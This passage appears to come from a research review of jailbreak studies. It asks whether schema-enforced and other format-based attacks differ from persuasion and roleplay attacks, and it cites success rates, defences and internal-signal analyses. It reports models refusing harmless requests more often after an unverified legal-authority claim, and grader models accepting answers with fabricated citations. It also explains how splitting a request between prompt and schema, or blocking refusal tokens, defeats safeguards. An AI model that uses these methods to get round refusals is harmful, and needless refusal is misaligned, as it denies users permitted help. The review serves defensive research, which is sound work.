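| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

The correct answers were also made to sound casual or unsure, which could have made graders less likely to accept them. Tone probably explains only a small part of the result. All three models scored at least 92% in a similar test where the wrong answers sounded certain but had no citations and the correct ones sounded hesitant.

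The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while self-critique corrected 28. When critiquing its decisions, Claude often identified a citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still reported no bias because the wrong answer seemed more relevant to the question.

The warning may be less effective than it looks. The answer with citations was always wrong, so a grader that always chose the other answer would have scored 100%. The warning pushed graders toward that choice by telling them to ignore references and not to penalise answers that sounded unsure. A fairer test would include correct answers with genuine citations, to show whether the warning makes graders undervalue them.

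Hiding the source may be a better remedy when its identity is irrelevant. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), 12 models chose between items such as products, hotels and papers. An item that met one fewer requirement than its rival still won about two-thirds of the time if the model favored its source and disfavored the rival's. Hiding the source weakened this preference, as did supplying missing information about the items.

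### Authority and refusals

In 2024, *The Dark Side of Trust* found that citing authoritative sources could make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that academic references had a stronger effect than blog posts or news articles.

An unverified claim of authority can also make a model refuse more. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small open-weight models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with and without a statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Three of the models refused significantly more often with the statement, and the fourth rarely refused. Two of them refused more after the statement than after an explicit instruction to ignore content restrictions.

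The effect also appeared with real court documents. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to extract information from English versions of Swiss criminal judgments, it refused 18.8% of passages without the supreme-court statement and 69.0% with it.

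## Do format-based attacks differ in kind from content-based ones?

A persuasive prompt is meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. An enforced schema can prevent the model from refusing even when it otherwise would. If this is a difference in kind, developers need a separate defence for each attack, and a model that resists persuasion may still be easy to attack through format. If both attacks exploit the same weakness, better safety training could protect against both.

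### Three tests

Suppose a player wants the quiz assistant to reveal the winning city before the closing date. The player could claim to be an organiser, or could tamper with the website's software so that it accepts only a city's name as the assistant's reply. These attacks can be compared in three ways. The first is where the attacker's influence enters, which is the chat in one case and the software's settings in the other. The second is what fails inside the model. The assistant might not recognise that the answer is secret, might recognise it but become less inclined to refuse, or might remain inclined to refuse but be unable to. The third is the practical question of whether a defence that stops one attack also stops the other.

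These tests can disagree, since two attacks may reach the model by different routes and exploit the same weakness. The routes differ in what they change in the formula for constrained decoding, which depends on the text so far, $h$, the model's own probabilities, $p$, and the set of permitted tokens, $A(h)$. Persuasion, a stated format and a fixed opening all change $h$, and through it $p$. Only an enforced constraint changes $A(h)$. But each token that the software forces into the answer becomes part of $h$, so the constraint then also works like a fixed opening.

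### Separate channels for the prompt and the schema

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, CCS 2026) makes the fullest case for a difference. It distinguishes the "data plane", which carries the prompt and the reply, from the "control plane", which carries the schema that the decoding software enforces. Different people may control the two, since a user types the prompt while the schema usually comes from a developer's software. The paper's project page lists ways an attacker might supply the schema, such as through a malicious tool or a compromised server.

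In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a detector that examines only the prompt cut the success rates of five prompt-based attacks to below 1%. It had no effect when the harmful requests were in the schema and the prompt was harmless.

A checker then read the prompt and the schema together before GPT-4o answered. The paper's strongest attack, which splits a request between the two so that neither part looks harmful, still succeeded 75.8% of the time, down from 99.8% without the checker. The best prompt-based attack fell from 96.0% to 26.0%, but it faced a different checker, so the 50-point gap partly reflects the difference between the checkers.

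An enforced constraint can also disable a defence directly. Some models learn to produce the end-of-text token when a response turns harmful. If the schema requires more fields, the software blocks that token and the model has to continue. One remedy Zhang and colleagues propose is a refusal token that no schema can block. It would not help against persuasion, because a persuaded model was already able to refuse.

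The study left out Anthropic's models, whose public interface did not offer this kind of schema enforcement at the time. Anthropic has since added it (*ExtractBench*, 2026).

### A conflict between instructions and safety

The argument that format-based and content-based attacks do not differ in kind starts with *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed many jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the two against each other. A demand for an agreeable opening does this, because the model must either disobey a harmless-looking instruction or begin as if complying. The same explanation covers persuasion, which gives the model reasons to regard helping as the right response. Chen and colleagues also describe their forced-choice questions as a competition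 between following instructions and avoiding harm.

Wei and colleagues' second explanation, mismatched generalisation, applies when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model may be able to read encoded text without having learned to refuse requests written in it. CodeShield addresses much the same problem in outputs, where a model can write code but has learned to refuse only in prose. Together, the two explanations account for most format-based attacks without a new category.

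They are broad, however, and the idea of competing objectives in particular predicts little unless it specifies which objective will win. It also poorly describes cases where the software blocks every refusal. The model then cannot refuse even if its safety training favours refusing as strongly as ever, so the objectives are hardly competing.

A schema attack still depends on the model to write the harmful content. Zhang and colleagues describe two stages. The schema first forces certain text into the answer, and the model then completes the harmful content in unconstrained fields. They compare this to fixed openings and cite the shallow-alignment view to explain it. Their analysis of token probabilities in one model, Phi-3.5-MoE, also shows how much depends on the second stage. The model was almost certain to refuse a direct request. A JSON format roughly halved that probability, and the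 schema attack eliminated direct refusals, but harmless continuations remained likely. Harmful ones became the most likely only after the researchers added a system prompt, which is a change to content rather than format.

### A gap in coverage

The detector's failure shows that nobody was checking the schema, but it need not mean that the model has a new weakness. It could be like the failure of an email filter that never opens attachments. Such a filter will miss a scam in an attached letter, even if the same letter in the body of the message would fool the same people.

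Another result from Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. Their simpler attack, which puts the harmful text openly in the schema, succeeded 95.8% of the time on average across three commercial models. When a checker read the schema, the rate fell to 7.9%. Only the attack that divides the request between prompt and schema still worked against the checker.

They also tested Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal states when they begin to represent harmful output. Because this defence works inside the model, it does not depend on which channel an attack uses. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for Llama 3 8B on 50 requests.

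| Attack | Ordinary model | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 82 | 6 |
| Schema only | 84 | 32 |
| Request split between prompt and schema | 24 | 14 |
| Prompt and schema attacks combined | 94 | 78 |

The defence helped against both channels, though less against the schema. This result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that safety training alone cannot stop such attacks, unless "stop" means "stop completely".

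Zhang and colleagues' best evidence for a difference is the combined attack. If the prompt attack and the schema attack had independent chances of beating the defence, at least one would succeed about 36% of the time (1 − 0.94 × 0.68), but the combination succeeded 78% of the time. They suggest that the prompt keeps the harmful internal state from forming, so the defence has nothing to disrupt, and the schema then commits the model to an answer. They conclude that the two attack surfaces are independent.

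But parts of a single content-based attack can reinforce each other just as strongly. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided roleplay prompts into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions, and tested all eight combinations on four open-weight models. Without a persona, adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by an average of 53.7 percentage points, and the two parts had more effect together than apart. Reinforcement shows that two parts of an attack have different functions, and many attacks contain several parts.

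### Signals inside the model

To find out what fails inside a model, researchers need to separate recognising harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

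The researchers then pushed the activations for harmless requests along each direction and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. The model's answer changed to yes when they pushed along the harmfulness direction, but generally not when they pushed along the refusal direction, even though that made the model refuse in ordinary use.

A model that complies with a persuasive jailbreak often still represents the request as harmful. A classifier that used Qwen2's own harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

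*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals under three other content-based attacks. Chowdhury and colleagues did something similar for roleplay, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied fixed openings.

| Attack | Recognition of harm | Refusal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | kept | suppressed | Chua and colleagues |
| Automated rewording | suppressed | active | Chua and colleagues |
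| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed | Chua and colleagues |
| Roleplay | mostly kept | weakened before the answer starts | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Fixed opening | unchanged | overridden early in the answer | Kwon |

The content-based attacks differ from one another at least as much as they differ from fixed openings. Roleplay closely resembles fixed openings. When roleplay overcame a refusal, the harm signal at the request kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength along the original direction, while the corresponding signal just before the answer kept only 9% to 14%. When the model still refused, the signal just before the answer kept 26% to 30%.

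A fixed opening comes after the prompt, so it cannot change the activations the model has already computed for the prompt. Kwon found that a fixed opening cut a small Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%, although harmful requests were just as easy to identify from its activations. Adding the harm signal back over the first half of the response restored refusal in 42% of cases, compared with only 6% for the second half.

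Kwon also tested why the opening works. When he stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the opening, harmful content in a base model fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere changed nothing. Base models have no safety training to defeat, so most of the opening's effect must come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, traced the tendency to continue an opening to particular attention heads. They tested the same words inside the user's message and after it. Words placed after the message worked like the opening of an answer and made harmful answers much more common. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded against Llama-2 16.0% of the time. Strengthening three heads that support safety cut this to 4.4%, and strengthening three that support continuation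 raised it to 64.2%. This links competing objectives to specific parts of the model, at least for one type of attack on an old model.

None of these studies enforced a schema, but part of the answer follows from how models work. If the prompt stays the same, turning on enforcement can't change any activation before the first token of the answer, so enforcement alone cannot weaken a model's recognition of harm or its initial tendency to refuse. In practice the prompt often changes too, and the tool-specification study found that schema text weakens the refusal signal even when it is only included in the prompt.

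### Whether corrections and defences transfer

If all these attacks share one mechanism, a correction for one should also work against the others. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed how one class of jailbreak shifts a model's activations and used that shift to counteract other classes. Corrections computed from attacks that asked for JSON or a certain opening also worked against persona attacks, and corrections from persona attacks worked against those format-based attacks. *JailbreakLens* (2024) similarly found that more effective attacks tended to suppress refusal signals and strengthen signals of agreement.

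The models were early, and Ball and colleagues tested only formats stated in the prompt. The correction may also transfer simply because it makes a model refuse more of everything, which would work against any attack. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the effect of their scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) suggests instead that different types of jailbreak work through different mechanisms. Classifiers that read a model's activations could predict whether a jailbreak would succeed if they had been trained on its type, but they did consistently poorly on other types. If successful attacks do share a mechanism, such classifiers can't easily detect it.

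A defence's failure to transfer between two attacks is poor evidence that one is format-based and the other content-based, because defences transfer unevenly even among content-based attacks. HARC trains a model so that its harm and refusal signals rise together. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of persuasion attacks from 65.5% to 1.0%, but it cut the rate for requests disguised as code only from 35.0% to 29.0%, because the disguise had left almost no harm signal for the training to strengthen. Defences can also transfer between format-based and content-based attacks. Any-Depth Alignment's classifier for harmful answers after fixed openings also caught most of the answers that content-based attacks produced.

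### Stated formats, false authority and split requests

Attacks that state a required format in the prompt are hard to classify. The format restricts the answer, but it arrives as text, the model can disobey it, and a detector that reads prompts can flag it. In these three respects it resembles persuasion more than an enforced schema. Many content-based attacks also state a format. The closing instructions in Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay prompts included rules for the output, so part of the effect attributed to roleplay may come from format.

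Fabricated authority is a content-based attack, even though it borrows the appearance of a reference. An invented reference in a prompt can mislead the model, but it places no demand on the form of the answer. In AuthorityBench, such references made several models more sceptical rather than more compliant. A compulsory citation field is a format constraint, and it leads the model to invent a reference that misleads the reader. Looking up the reference catches both.

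A request split between prompt and schema uses both channels. Splitting is itself a form of disguise, and attackers also split requests within a single prompt. The attack works only if the model can put the parts back together. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low 24% success rate on Llama 3 8B to the model's limited reasoning, and report that GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to reassemble the request. Because it relies on the model's understanding, the attack has much in common with content-based ones. The schema adds a hiding place that many checkers don't inspect, and a test with both parts in the prompt would show how much that contributes.

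A schema is also partly content. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats field names as instructions, so two schemas that permit exactly the same values can influence a model differently.

On this evidence, enforced format constraints clearly differ from content-based attacks in where they enter the system, but constraints stated in the prompt do not. Evidence from inside the models doesn't show a general division between format-based and content-based attacks. The strongest remaining candidate for a difference in kind is an enforced format with no option to decline, because it can prevent a refusal even when the model's tendency to refuse is intact.

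### An experiment with eight conditions

A direct test would vary the wording, the enforcement and the option to decline in the same experiment. A harmless version could use the quiz assistant. Each question is either worded plainly or accompanied by the player's claim to be an organiser. The answer must come from a list of 500 cities, and either the software enforces this limit or only the prompt states it. The list either includes or omits the entry "not yet available".

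The assistant can reveal the right city, decline to answer, or evade the question by naming a wrong city. If it picked at random from the 500 cities, it would almost never name the right one. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate how often each view predicts the assistant would reveal the answer.

| Wording | Format | Decline option | If the attacks differ in kind | If they share one weakness |
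|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Stated | Present | 2 | 2 |
| Plain | Stated | Absent | 2 | 9 |
| Plain | Enforced | Present | 2 | 6 |
| Plain | Enforced | Absent | 80 | 23 |
| Persuasive | Stated | Present | 14 | 14 |
| Persuasive | Stated | Absent | 14 | 45 |
| Persuasive | Enforced | Present | 14 | 33 |
| Persuasive | Enforced | Absent | 80 | 71 |

In the column for a difference in kind, format matters only when it makes declining impossible. With plain wording, the assistant declines 97.5% of the time, reveals the answer 2% of the time and names a wrong city 0.5% of the time. If it can't decline, the other two outcomes keep the same ratio, so it reveals the answer 80% of the time. In this strict version, persuasion makes the assistant decline less often but doesn't change the ratio of right to wrong cities when it answers.

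In the shared-weakness column, every change acts on the same scale, the odds that the assistant reveals the answer. Persuasion multiplies those odds by 8, removing the option to decline by 5, and enforcement by 3. Persuasion still has an effect when the assistant cannot decline, because the assistant's reluctance then shows in how often it names a wrong city.

Two comparisons best distinguish the views: the effect of removing the decline option when the format is only stated, and the effect of persuasion when the software enforces the format and there is no decline option. The last row, which combines everything an attacker might want, barely distinguishes them.

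The multiple-choice study has already compared the first two rows for harmful requests. GPT-4o complied far more often without the decline option, even though nothing enforced the format. This result counts against the strict version of the claim that format-based attacks differ in kind from content-based ones, but the study did not test the effect of enforcement.

The three explanations from earlier sections imply different results. If models comply because they have no way to decline, the results should match the first set of predictions. If safety training mainly protects the start of a response, compliance should rise in the enforced rows whenever the schema fixes the first few tokens, even if it lets the model decline later. If structured text weakens refusal as the model reads it, stated and enforced formats should produce similar compliance, and both should produce more than free text.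 The experiment would therefore also need a version with no format.

The prompt has to contain the same schema text whether or not the software enforces the schema. Otherwise the experiment would compare two prompts as well as two decoders. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) points out that companies differ in how strictly they enforce schemas, so an open-weight model with a known decoder is the safest choice.

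Tests on harmless tasks show why experiments should test requesting a format separately from enforcing it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points in one model and 25.3 in another. But enforcement does not automatically make a model less safe. In an ordering task in *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), four models accepted unsafe orders slightly less often, by 0.3 to 5.0 points, when the software enforced the schema than when the prompt only stated it.

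Scoring also needs to distinguish producing refusal words from declining to answer, a distinction Zhao and colleagues accepted in an online discussion of their paper. A judge that searches for "I'm sorry" would not count a choice of "not yet available" as declining, which could make the decline option look useless. The experiment should also repeat every condition after the closing date, when the assistant ought to answer, to show whether the option makes it decline unnecessarily.

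### How ceiling effects could mislead

When an attack already succeeds almost every time, adding another can't raise the success rate much. Suppose the shared-weakness view is right, but the assistant reveals the answer 80% of the time even in the mildest condition. With the same multipliers, an enforced format with no decline option gives 98.4% for plain wording and 99.8% for persuasive wording. In 300 trials each, that is about 295 revealed answers versus 299. Persuasion would seem to have no effect once the assistant cannot decline, as the opposite view predicts.

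Percentage points can mislead even when rates are not close to 100%. In the shared-weakness column, removing the decline option from a stated format adds 7 points for plain wording and 31 for persuasive wording, although the odds rise fivefold in both cases. An analysis in percentage points would show an interaction between wording and format, although the model behind the numbers has none. Comparing odds avoids this problem, provided the rates are not too close to 0 or 100%.

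Very safe models cause the opposite problem. If none of 300 answers reveals the city, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, so a fivefold increase from 0.05% to 0.25% would go unnoticed.

Against the ordinary model, combining the prompt and schema attacks raised the success rate by only 10 points over the schema attack alone, because the schema attack already succeeded 84% of the time and left little room for improvement. Against the model defended with Circuit Breakers, the combination added 46 points.

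Kwon had the same problem with fixed openings. The full-strength opening made nearly every request succeed, so the strength of the harm signal could not predict which ones would. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. It tended to refuse the requests with the stronger harm signal, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. An experimenter could adjust the quiz in the same way, by making the player's claim less convincing or strengthening the instruction to keep the secret until most conditions fall between about 20% and 80%.
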